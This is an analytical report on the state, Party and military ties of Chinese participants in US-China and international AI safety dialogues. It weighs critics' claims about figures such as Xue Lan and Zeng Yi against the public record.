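# State and Military Ties of Chinese Participants in International AI Safety Dialogues

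## The dialogues, their Chinese participants and the institutions behind them

International AI safety dialogues are meetings at which researchers, policy scholars and sometimes officials from different countries discuss how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and what might prevent it. American and Chinese experts have held such talks on AI and national security since 2019, and a broader series among scientists began in 2023. Most of the Chinese participants work at public universities or state-backed laboratories. Critics argue that many of them have ties to the Chinese state, its armed forces or institutions under US trade restrictions, and that foreigners should discount what they say. This criticism conflates whether participants are free to say what they think with whether their statements indicate what Beijing intends, and the two questions may have different answers.

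### Official, semi-official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify these meetings by who attends. Track 1 means talks between governments. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) uses Track 1.5 for meetings that mix officials with outside experts, and Track 2 for meetings that only unofficial representatives attend.

The United States and China held their first official (Track 1) meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former US official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the meeting was "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, indicated that talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US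 launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. On 3 September, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) still described the 2024 meeting as the last official one.

The International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore organised for the second time in May 2026, fits the description of Track 1.5. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) lists as participants a member of the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, and people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei. Contributors to the first exchange, in April 2025, gave their views as individuals and did not commit their organisations.

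For Track 2, the clearest contrast with Geneva is a meeting of American and Chinese experts held in Thailand at about the same time, outside official channels. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the participants from both countries as influential experts with close government ties. The format is meant to include people with such ties. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in Track 2 talks with China, told the Brookings Institution podcast that it lets people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Experts whom officials ignore would be of little use in that role. Close government ties therefore do not by themselves distinguish the Chinese participants from the Americans. The kind of tie matters more, as does what happens to a person who departs from the official line.

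There is also a practical reason to ask about military ties in particular. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns in *Topics for Track IIs* that such talks might spread information about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities.

The Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counts 14 rounds. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the teams met in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, began a shared glossary, and agreed that humans must make any final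 decision to use nuclear weapons. A former US under secretary of defense for policy has led the American side, according to the Brookings Institution (2025).

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Xu and Sun complain that foreign policy and military professionals fill most Track 2 meetings on AI and that few scientists attend. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are an exception. Two of the four people who convened the first meeting, in October 2023, were Tsinghua professors: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who, like Yao, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. FAR, an AI safety research non-profit, organised the meeting in partnership with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible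 AI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

The Safe AI Forum now runs the series. It began as a project under FAR and has since become an independent non-profit, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The first took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Safe AI Forum worked with the Berggruen Institute in Venice and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in London. In Shanghai its partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the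 Shanghai AI Laboratory, both state-backed. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), another state-backed laboratory, has also been closely involved, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

Computer scientists make up the core of each meeting, joined by governance scholars and people from companies. The chief executives of the Chinese firms Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher at the American company Anthropic signed the Venice statement. Siddiqui et al. (2025) class IDAIS as Track 2, which is right for most attendees, but government officials have also been involved. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the Venice statement. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists finished their own discussions and then presented the statement they had just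 agreed to senior Chinese officials. Policymakers joined the Venice meeting on its second day for the same purpose.

Each meeting produces a consensus statement, which participants sign by name and the organisers publish in English and Chinese. The statements do not bind governments or the participants' employers. They typically describe a danger and then recommend steps to states and developers. The statement from the London meeting, held at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, opens with a one-sentence recommendation to states, then lists separate priorities for addressing AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

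The English and Chinese versions do not always match. Both appear in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which labels the Chinese text an official translation. The English text puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese text has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English footnote on "non-state actors" covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities able and willing to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. These differences look more like loose translation than politically motivated changes, but anyone quoting a signatory's position closely should check which version it comes from.

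### The recurring Chinese participants

A fairly small group of Chinese participants appears repeatedly. The table lists their main institutions and the statements they signed at the first three meetings.

| Participant | Institution and post | IDAIS statements signed, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) | Tsinghua University, dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of the College of AI; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, dean | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
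| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University, founding dean of AIR | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University, dean of the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | Beijing, Venice |
| Fu Ying | Tsinghua University, founding chair of CISS; former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice |
| Zeng Yi | Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), researcher; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, director | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
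| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory, director | None |
| Zhang Hongjiang | BAAI, founding chairman | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun | BAAI, chairman; Peking University, professor | Beijing |
| Wang Zhongyuan | BAAI, director | Beijing, Venice |

Zhou joined the series later, at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, which Yao, Xue and Fu also attended. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London statement. Several of the group also appear at other events. For example, Xue spoke at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill in April 2026, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

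Four of the nine people in the table are based mainly at Tsinghua, and three lead or have led BAAI. A fact about either institution is therefore relevant to several of them, and a critic who repeats it under each name can make it look like several independent findings.

### The official counterpart network

The same institutions stand behind China's answer to the government AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others set up from 2023. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in Paris in February 2025, is a network of existing bodies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts its eight founding members by type:

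- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and CASIA.
- State-backed laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Government-affiliated think tanks: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

Some of these bodies are closer to the government than others. CAICT is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for example, while Tsinghua is a university. All eight, however, are subject to state supervision, as *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. DigiChina, the Stanford University project that published it, found no clear sign at the launch that the network was itself a government office.

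Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not among the eight, although its name and purpose seem to make it an obvious candidate. Zeng is still linked to the network through CASIA, where he is a research fellow. A joint statement from AIR Net (2025), a research network whose inauguration Zeng co-chaired, lists both of his posts but gives the Beijing institute's name as the "Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance". Searches that use only one of the institute's English names can therefore miss part of his record.

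### Who pays for these institutions and who runs them

Tsinghua and Peking University come under China's Ministry of Education. They are funded by the central government, competitive research grants, contracts with ministries and companies, student fees and donations. Under the Higher Education Law, the president of a public university runs it under the leadership of the university's Communist Party committee. The committee sets the general direction, oversees political education, and decides the internal structure and who heads the schools and departments. The president manages teaching, research and daily administration. The Party secretary, who leads the committee, normally makes the final decision on major questions. At Tsinghua and Peking University, the central Party leadership chooses both the secretary and the president, and both posts carry the rank of vice-minister.

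CASIA is an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, and depends heavily on state money. CASIA, too, has a Party committee alongside its director.

The newer laboratories have a looser structure. Beijing's city government and the national science ministry backed the creation of BAAI in 2018, and Shanghai's government did the same for the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020. Such laboratories partner with universities and companies, and have more freedom than universities over hiring and pay. They also have Party organisations, since the Party's constitution requires one in any workplace with three or more full Party members.

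Public money and a Party committee are thus normal at elite Chinese research institutions. They let the authorities put pressure on a participant through his or her employer, which matters for independence. But they are weak evidence about any one person, because they apply equally to a professor of medieval history.

### Military links, and whose links they are

Some of the accusations go beyond state employment and allege links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission. Many are based on military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian research, firms and universities serve military modernisation and moving military technology into civilian use. Others are based on the Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of foreign bodies to which exports of US-controlled goods and technology need a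 licence.

A personal tie is a post, contract, grant or publication that connects a named participant to the state or the military. An institutional tie belongs to the participant's university or laboratory, whether or not the participant has any part in it. If an engineering department takes a navy contract, the whole university has a military tie. An economist there would acquire a personal tie by joining a navy research project or writing a paper with officers at a military academy, but not from the department's contract alone. A participant can also have a personal tie when their employer does no military work.

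Personal and institutional ties are harder to separate for people who lead an institution. A laboratory's director can usually approve or refuse its contracts, so an institutional tie is stronger evidence about Zhou Bowen or Wang Zhongyuan than about a junior researcher at the same laboratory. Even for directors, the date matters. The US Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List in March 2025, a year after Huang Tiejun and Wang signed the Beijing statement. The listing is a US government judgement about the academy and does not show that either man did military work.

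## Official posts and state-media appearances: the case against individual participants

The most public dispute about Chinese participants' official posts concerned Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who spoke on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. They joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The panel was not part of an established dialogue series, but Xue and Zeng have both signed IDAIS statements, and most of what critics said about them would apply equally to their part in those meetings.

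A month earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed wider rules on AI. Many critics treated the panel and the bill as parts of one campaign.

### What Xue and Zeng said

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a full transcript. Sanders asked Xue whether countries had united against AI risk as they had against nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that they had tried, but that the AI summits, UN bodies and regional initiatives were too fragmented to be effective. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, regulation moving more slowly than the technology, and geopolitics. He later called the US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" because a disruptive innovation could change which companies lead. He proposed "safe zones" where the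 two countries could work together, for example on safety standards and protocols, and wanted both to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

Sanders also asked what China was doing to regulate AI. Xue said that Chinese regulators act quickly and correct their rules later, work with companies to identify risks, and avoid heavy penalties unless there is a clear danger to the public. He listed China's data and cybersecurity laws, its temporary measures on generative AI, and the voluntary commitments that Chinese companies had signed in Shanghai in 2025. He conceded that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there" but named none. This answer could have come from a government briefing and is the transcript's best evidence for the view that Xue was presenting his government's case.

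Zeng spoke more about the technology. He agreed that prominent warnings about extinction were not exaggerated and repeated his support for a halt to superintelligence. Citing the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, he argued that it may be impossible to prove that AI is perfectly safe, so researchers can only make it as safe as possible. Krueger expected superintelligent machines to push humans aside, but Zeng openly disagreed, saying they might be altruistic if people designed them well and behaved better themselves. He also opposed giving AI control over nuclear weapons. He spoke about China briefly and uncritically, pointing to new rules from ten ministries on AI services that imitate people, which include protections for children.

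Zeng added that the world needs scientists in "a very independent role" and noted that all four speakers came from science or science policy. Critics reject that description of him and Xue.

### The objections and Sanders's reply

The critics made different claims, and some had little to do with either man's record. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, complained in a post on X that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Domino Theory reported. He also argued that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Both objections would apply equally to a Japanese or British scientist with no government post. Bessent did not oppose all talks with China. In May he said the two governments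 would discuss how to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, and that they could do so only because the United States was "in the lead", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI, but that Americans should not partner with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. He was treating a conversation with Xue and Zeng as one with the Party.

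Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, gave two reasons for concern. He described Tsinghua as a top university "with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party", and he pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus AI, a startup whose founders had moved to Singapore. The first reason applies to Xue only through his institution, as it does to everyone else who works there. Harrigan did not suggest that either speaker had any part in the Manus decision.

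Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security". In the remarks that the left-leaning American blog Crooks and Liars (2026) reproduced, he accused Sanders of embracing Chinese communism but did not mention Xue or Zeng. Although Crawford has access to intelligence, these remarks are therefore not evidence about either of them.

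The Washington Post's editorial board opposed Sanders's approach to cooperation with China under the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". But Pekingnology quotes it as calling Xue and Zeng "two Chinese academics" who argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. That is a loose summary of what they said. Xue mentioned UN bodies mainly as examples of fragmented efforts, and Zeng mentioned the UN only to recall that he had once briefed the Security Council.

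Other critics called the two men officials. Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to President Trump, described them in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026) as "top Chinese AI officials" and representatives of America's greatest adversary. Fox News described them as officials linked to China's science ministry. None of these critics explained what the men's posts involve, which determines whether "academic" or "official" is the better word.

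Sanders responded to complaints from Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen by saying that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that he also saw no contradiction between competing with China and cooperating on safety. His comparison is a reasonable answer to someone who objects to the presence of foreigners, but it does not answer Sobolik, because everyone knows that Xi speaks for the Chinese state, and the dispute about Xue and Zeng is over whether they do too.

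Sanders did disclose some of their official roles, introducing Xue as chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng as a member. He also mentioned that Xue was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution and that Zeng had belonged to the UN's advisory board on AI. He left out Xue's position as a Counsellor of the State Council, which became central to the criticism a few weeks later.

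### What the posts involve

Xue's title, Counsellor of the State Council, is an advisory one. It is easily confused with State Councillor, the title of senior members of China's cabinet who rank just below the vice-premiers. Under regulations in force since 2010, the premier appoints counsellors to study policy questions, report on public opinion, and offer the government suggestions and criticism. They do not run ministries or issue rules. The regulations also give counsellors a part in "united front" work, through which the Communist Party builds support among influential people outside its ranks. The government is therefore unlikely to choose anyone hostile to it.

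The committee Xue chairs is also advisory. China's science ministry set up the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee in 2019, and the committee has issued principles and a code of ethics for AI. English sources use several versions of its name, including "Professional Committee". At the panel, Xue described the principles as general guidance that came before China's binding laws on data and cybersecurity. The binding rules on AI come from other bodies. For example, Zeng attributed the recent measures on human-like AI to ten ministries, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator.

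Neither man's advisory role appears to be his main job. Both run research institutes, and Xue is also dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua. None of the critics says whether the two men are paid for their advisory work, but it would make little difference, because an unpaid adviser to a ministry may care as much about keeping its goodwill as one who receives a modest fee.

Zeng and Xue are also more than outsiders whom the government occasionally consults. Zeng told TIME magazine that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". Fox News quoted the remark but got his name wrong. Citing TIME, Fox also reported that Xue helped establish a national AI safety body, apparently CnAISDA, meant to connect technical experts with policymakers. Both men evidently have some influence on Chinese AI policy, and foreign researchers value their participation partly for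 that reason.

"Government adviser" is therefore more accurate than "official" or "independent academic". Many governments appoint professors to expert committees, and few people assume those professors speak for the government whenever they appear in public. Chinese advisers may have much less freedom to disagree than advisers elsewhere, but that depends on the rules and penalties they face, which can't be inferred from their titles.

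### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

The most detailed case against Xue and Zeng appeared on 18 May 2026 in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*. Its author, Sam Lyman, the institute's head of research, argues that foreign actors are encouraging American opposition to AI through three channels: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of non-profits funded by the Shanghai-based American businessman Neville Roy Singham, and grants from European billionaires. Lyman places Xue and Zeng under state media and describes the Sanders panel as the culmination of all three channels.

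Lyman first claims that both men are affiliated with the Chinese government. He identifies Xue as a Counsellor of the State Council and chair of the science ministry's committee. Sanders's own introduction confirms the committee post. But Lyman also calls the pair "two officials tied to the Chinese government", which suggests executive authority that an advisory post does not carry. He lists no government post for Zeng beyond the directorship of the Beijing institute, although Zeng's membership of Xue's committee would have helped Lyman's case.

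The second claim is that Xue and Zeng have spent years promoting the Party's views on AI governance in English-language state media. Lyman gives the following examples.

| Date | Person | Outlet | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Zeng | China Daily | Opinion article on China's approach to AI ethics |
| Since 2023 | Zeng | Global Times | At least four items, including three opinion articles |
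| February 2025 | Xue | CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm | Interview about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek |
| May 2025 | Zeng | CGTN | Long interview about "Western-centric" AI governance |
| 2024–25 | Xue | China Daily and Global Times | At least six items |

Zeng's China Daily article is the most telling example. In it he opposed "the building of exclusive groups" and called for "a community with a shared future for mankind powered by AI", adapting one of Xi's best-known foreign policy slogans. The article shows that Zeng was willing to sign a piece using official language in an official newspaper. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone told him to write it, or whether he says the same things when he chooses his own words.

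The number of appearances proves less than Lyman suggests. The Party or the state controls all of China's major news organisations, so any Chinese scholar who comments regularly in the national press will appear often in state media, whatever their relationship with the government. Editors at those outlets also have good reason to choose experts whose sincere opinions suit them, and a list of articles cannot show whether a scholar is such an expert or a spokesman.

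Lyman's third claim links these appearances to American data centres. He writes that Xue and Zeng had been carrying out state media's "playbook" on the same American policy debates that the Sanders bill addresses. He cites Chinese state media criticism of American data centres in a CGTN video from October 2025, a China Daily article from March 2026 and Global Times coverage from April 2026. But he does not attribute any of it to either man, and none of the appearances he describes in detail is about data centres. At the panel, Xue and Zeng did not discuss data centres or the bill. Zeng said he was not arguing against powerful AI, only saying that its present design was poor.

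The fourth claim concerns US export controls on advanced chips, and it contains two errors. Lyman dates Xue's CGTN interview to 20 February 2025 and then places it "less than three months" before the panel, when the gap was actually 14 months. Later in the report, he says Xue made the same argument against export controls "two months later, on a US Senate platform". Lyman probably misread the year, but the mistake makes the interview look like a rehearsal for the panel.

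The second error is more serious, because Xue did not make that argument at the panel. He does not mention export controls or chips in the transcript that Pekingnology published. Neither topic appears in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), the version of his answers published by his own institute, the Institute for AI International Governance. That version differs slightly in wording and includes a question from Sanders about geopolitical rivalry that is missing from Pekingnology's transcript, so it may be based on answers Xue prepared beforehand. If so, he had not planned to raise export controls either.

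Lyman also quotes the original interview inconsistently. He first correctly attributes the word "counterproductive" to CGTN's summary of Xue's argument, but later writes that Xue himself called the controls counterproductive. The summary may well be fair, since Xue reportedly argued that American restrictions had driven Chinese companies to innovate. But a state broadcaster's paraphrase should not be treated as a scholar's own words when the question is whether he repeats the state's message.

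Lyman's largest claim is that the panel resulted from an influence campaign. He offers no evidence about who proposed inviting Xue and Zeng, and no message, payment or instruction that connects a Chinese government body to the event. In his conclusion, he leaves open whether the three channels formally coordinate, which he calls a question for law enforcement and the intelligence community. This is much more cautious than his position in the introduction.

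The institute has its own interests in the debate. It promotes policies that support Bitcoin's growth, according to Domino Theory, and it describes American leadership in computing infrastructure, including for AI, as essential to national security. Lyman was previously public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital-asset and AI infrastructure company, and an adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent, who had attacked the panel before it took place. These connections give readers a reason to check Lyman's work, and the same would be true if a Chinese institute had published a similar report about American scientists. They do not make his claims false, and the posts he attributes to Xue are real.

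Domino Theory faulted the report for lacking rigorous independent investigation. It also cited Samm Sacks, a specialist in US-China technology policy, who thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting arguments already circulating in the United States rather than planting them. If Sacks is right, Chinese coverage of data centres is some evidence of Beijing's preferences, but it cannot explain why Americans oppose the centres, let alone why a senator invited two professors.

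### The argument from Beijing's past conduct

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, make a broader objection to dialogue that applies whoever takes part. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), they argue that Beijing routinely turns international cooperation to its own advantage, and they expect it to do the same with AI safety.

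De la Bruyère and Picarsic cite several episodes. In 2006 China agreed to make a Westinghouse reactor the core of its nuclear energy programme. Over the following decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs and other data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. Beijing has made repeated climate pledges while building coal-fired power stations at a record rate. It voted for UN sanctions on North Korea, yet in 2022 the G7 countries and others asked it, without success, to stop helping sanctioned petroleum products reach the country. De la Bruyère and Picarsic also accuse China of withholding vital information early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They add that the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory that had received American funds, though its origin remains disputed.

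They predict from this record that Beijing would offer to work on AI safety in exchange for easier access to American technology and data. They also expect it to help write agreements that hold back American companies, break those agreements itself, and then demand further concessions for complying in future. They conclude that China should have to earn cooperation.

This is a serious argument about treaties and technology-sharing between governments. It explains why an American negotiator should insist on verification and be slow to relax export controls. It is less relevant to unofficial scientific meetings. An IDAIS statement does not commit the United States to anything, so China cannot gain an advantage by breaking it. The Westinghouse case is a warning for scientists, because a partner stole technical knowledge, but organisers can reduce that risk by keeping sensitive material out of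 the discussion.

De la Bruyère and Picarsic do not name any participant in the dialogues. All of their evidence concerns the behaviour of the Chinese state. Their argument would be just as strong if every Chinese scientist involved were independent, because Beijing might still ignore the scientists' advice. The record therefore contains no evidence to support critics who use it to discredit Xue or Zeng personally.

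### Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin

Among the other regular participants, whose records vary a good deal, Fu Ying has by far the closest connection to the state. She was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, and then vice foreign minister until 2013. She then chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was the legislature's spokeswoman. She stayed on as a vice-chair until 2023, so she still held an official position when the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019.

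By then, Fu had made a career of presenting China's position to foreigners. This is good evidence that she understands official thinking and has contacts in government, and a reason to expect her to defend Chinese policy. It does not show that she was acting on instructions at any particular meeting. Former officials are common in this kind of diplomacy, including on the American side.

Andrew Yao has spent his career as a scientist. He won the Turing Award in 2000 while at Princeton, moved to Tsinghua in 2004, and later gave up his US citizenship to become a full member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In June 2024 Xi Jinping replied to a letter from Yao and praised his teaching and research over the twenty years since his return to China. Few scientists receive a letter from Xi, and state media publicised this one widely.

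The letter is better evidence of Yao's standing than of Xi's views on AI, though commentators have sometimes treated it as a sign that Xi shares Yao's concerns. Xi was honouring a famous scientist who had left a leading American university for a Chinese one, and the Party has obvious reasons to celebrate such people. Yao had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing only three months earlier, so he had evidently not lost the leadership's favour by warning about AI. The leadership may have agreed with his warnings, but it may also have considered them harmless.

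Zhang Ya-Qin made his career mainly in business. He held senior positions at Microsoft, including in its Chinese research operations, and was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu from 2014 to 2019. He then moved to Tsinghua, a public university. His job there is his main link to the state, an ordinary tie that does not by itself show that he represents Beijing.

Calling all the Chinese participants "officials" therefore fits Fu's past career, but it exaggerates Xue's and Zeng's advisory roles and is misleading about Yao and Zhang.

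### From holding a post to speaking for the state

The critics rarely set out their reasoning in full. In its strongest form, the case against Xue and Zeng runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese government bodies have appointed both men to advisory posts.
2. Both men have repeated government positions in state media.
3. Anyone with such a post and such a record speaks for the state, even when he or she appears as a scholar.
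4. The Chinese state wants the United States to slow its development of AI.
5. Therefore, Xue and Zeng's remarks at the Capitol were part of a state effort to slow American AI.

The public record clearly supports the premise about their official posts and, to a lesser degree, the premise about state media. Zeng used Xi's slogan, which is a direct example, but for Xue the critics rely largely on a broadcaster's summary and a count of appearances.

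The claim about Beijing's wishes is plausible but harder to establish. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* asserts that China appears to be trying to suppress American breakthroughs by stoking opposition to data centres. Articles in Chinese state media fit that interpretation, but they would also fit the simpler one that the outlets criticise the United States on whatever subject Americans are already arguing about.

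The argument depends most on the premise that such people speak for the state, which is also the premise the critics support least. Supporting evidence could include a letter of instruction, proof that an official had approved the speakers' remarks in advance, or a record of either man changing his position when the government changed its own. Lyman and the other critics produce nothing of this kind. They generally infer from a person's official post that he speaks for the state, as Grogan does when he calls the two men representatives of an adversary.

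The posts do support the more modest conclusion that foreigners who meet only government advisers and state-media commentators will hear a narrower range of Chinese opinion than exists, even if everyone they meet is sincere. Governments and editors tend to choose people whose views they can tolerate. Organisers could partly correct for this by inviting more junior researchers and scholars without government appointments, although these people may find it harder to get permission to attend.

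The case also has very little to do with the Chinese military. Xue's posts are under the State Council and the science ministry, Fu's were in the foreign ministry and the legislature, and the newspapers and broadcaster that Lyman cites belong to the civilian propaganda system. Lyman does not allege in his report that Xue or Zeng has worked for the PLA. Stoll, one of the panel's critics, raises the military in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, citing Tsinghua's cooperation with the armed forces and Chinese hackers' targeting of Alaskan networks in 2018. She does not connect Xue with either, and Zeng's institute is not part of Tsinghua.

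## University declarations, military contracts and network records

Most public evidence of military ties consists of documents about institutions, and its quality varies widely. In 2018 a Tsinghua vice-president wrote that China's military leadership had asked the university to build a laboratory for military AI, and PLA procurement notices from 2023 and 2024 list both Tsinghua and CASIA as suppliers. The evidence for other claims is much weaker. The accusation that Tsinghua hacked networks in Alaska rests on one internet address, and a report linked Baidu to a PLA laboratory based only on three questions that military researchers typed into chatbots.

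### Tsinghua's declaration of 2018

You Zheng, then a vice-president of Tsinghua, published an article about AI and military-civil fusion on 8 June 2018. Elsa Kania, an American specialist in Chinese military technology, translated it, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an extract in *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The article is the strongest single document about any of the participants' institutions, because in it a senior Tsinghua official describes the university's military work to Chinese readers in detail and with approval.

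According to You Zheng, the veteran AI researcher Zhang Bo and his team had taken on a project on human-machine cooperation in future combat, with a budget of more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million). The Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission funded it through a programme for frontier defence technology. Kania put the word "combat" in brackets in her English version of the project's title, but the Chinese title includes the standard military term for combat operations, so the research was meant for military use from the start.

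The same commission had also asked Tsinghua to build a "high-end military intelligence laboratory", according to the Washington Examiner's *This university wants to use AI to boost China's military* (2024). "Military intelligence" here seems to mean AI for military use, not espionage, since You Zheng said it has much in common with general AI. He wrote that Tsinghua therefore regarded the laboratory as a core part of its contribution to the national AI strategy.

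Much less information is available about what became of the laboratory. You Zheng described a task that the military had given Tsinghua, not a completed laboratory. The Washington Examiner quoted the passage six years later but did not report whether the laboratory had opened, who ran it or what it had produced. The newspaper added that Tsinghua has eight major laboratories doing defence research. That figure may be old, because the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that launched a database of Chinese universities' defence links in 2019, had already counted at least eight. Neither the newspaper nor ASPI says whether the laboratory You Zheng described is among them.

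Chinese university leaders have good reason to advertise their support for national strategies, so You Zheng's general statements of commitment may be inflated. His account of the combat project is harder to dismiss because he gave its funder, its budget and the team responsible. The project is a personal tie for Zhang Bo. The evidence is weaker for Zhu Jun, an associate professor, because You Zheng described him as a member of the team but did not say that he worked on this project. Neither man is among the nine recurring dialogue participants listed earlier, and the passages about the project and the laboratory mention none of the four based at Tsinghua.

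You Zheng also praised Zhang Bo's team for its research on adversarial attack and defence, which studies how to fool AI systems with misleading inputs and how to protect them. The team had won all three titles in an international competition that Google organised. Kania translated the purpose of this research as "safety/security", because Chinese has one word for both. The same methods could make a civilian AI system more reliable or protect a weapon's targeting software, so a researcher can have both real expertise in AI safety and a military funder. This also happens in the United States, where the Pentagon funded the AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu while he led a centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to the Washington Examiner.

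Two years later, You Zheng was still recommending closer links between civilian and military research. *Research on Innovation Path of Artificial Intelligence Technology Based on Comparative Analysis* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, compares AI with nuclear energy and solar power. It proposes that China first convert civilian research directly to military use, then have civilian and military bodies innovate together, and finally let military demand drive civilian demand. It also calls for more research on AI ethics. The paper is policy advice and does not show that any particular project went ahead. Xue Ying, one of the co-authors, is a different person from Xue Lan.

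ASPI reported other military links at Tsinghua in *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*, published in The Strategist. One of the university's defence laboratories works on air-to-air missiles. In 2013, China's nuclear weapons programme was sponsoring 40 Tsinghua doctoral students, who had to work for it after graduating. Tsinghua also has clearance for classified research, but so do more than 150 other Chinese universities, so the clearance is much less informative than the missile laboratory or the sponsored students.

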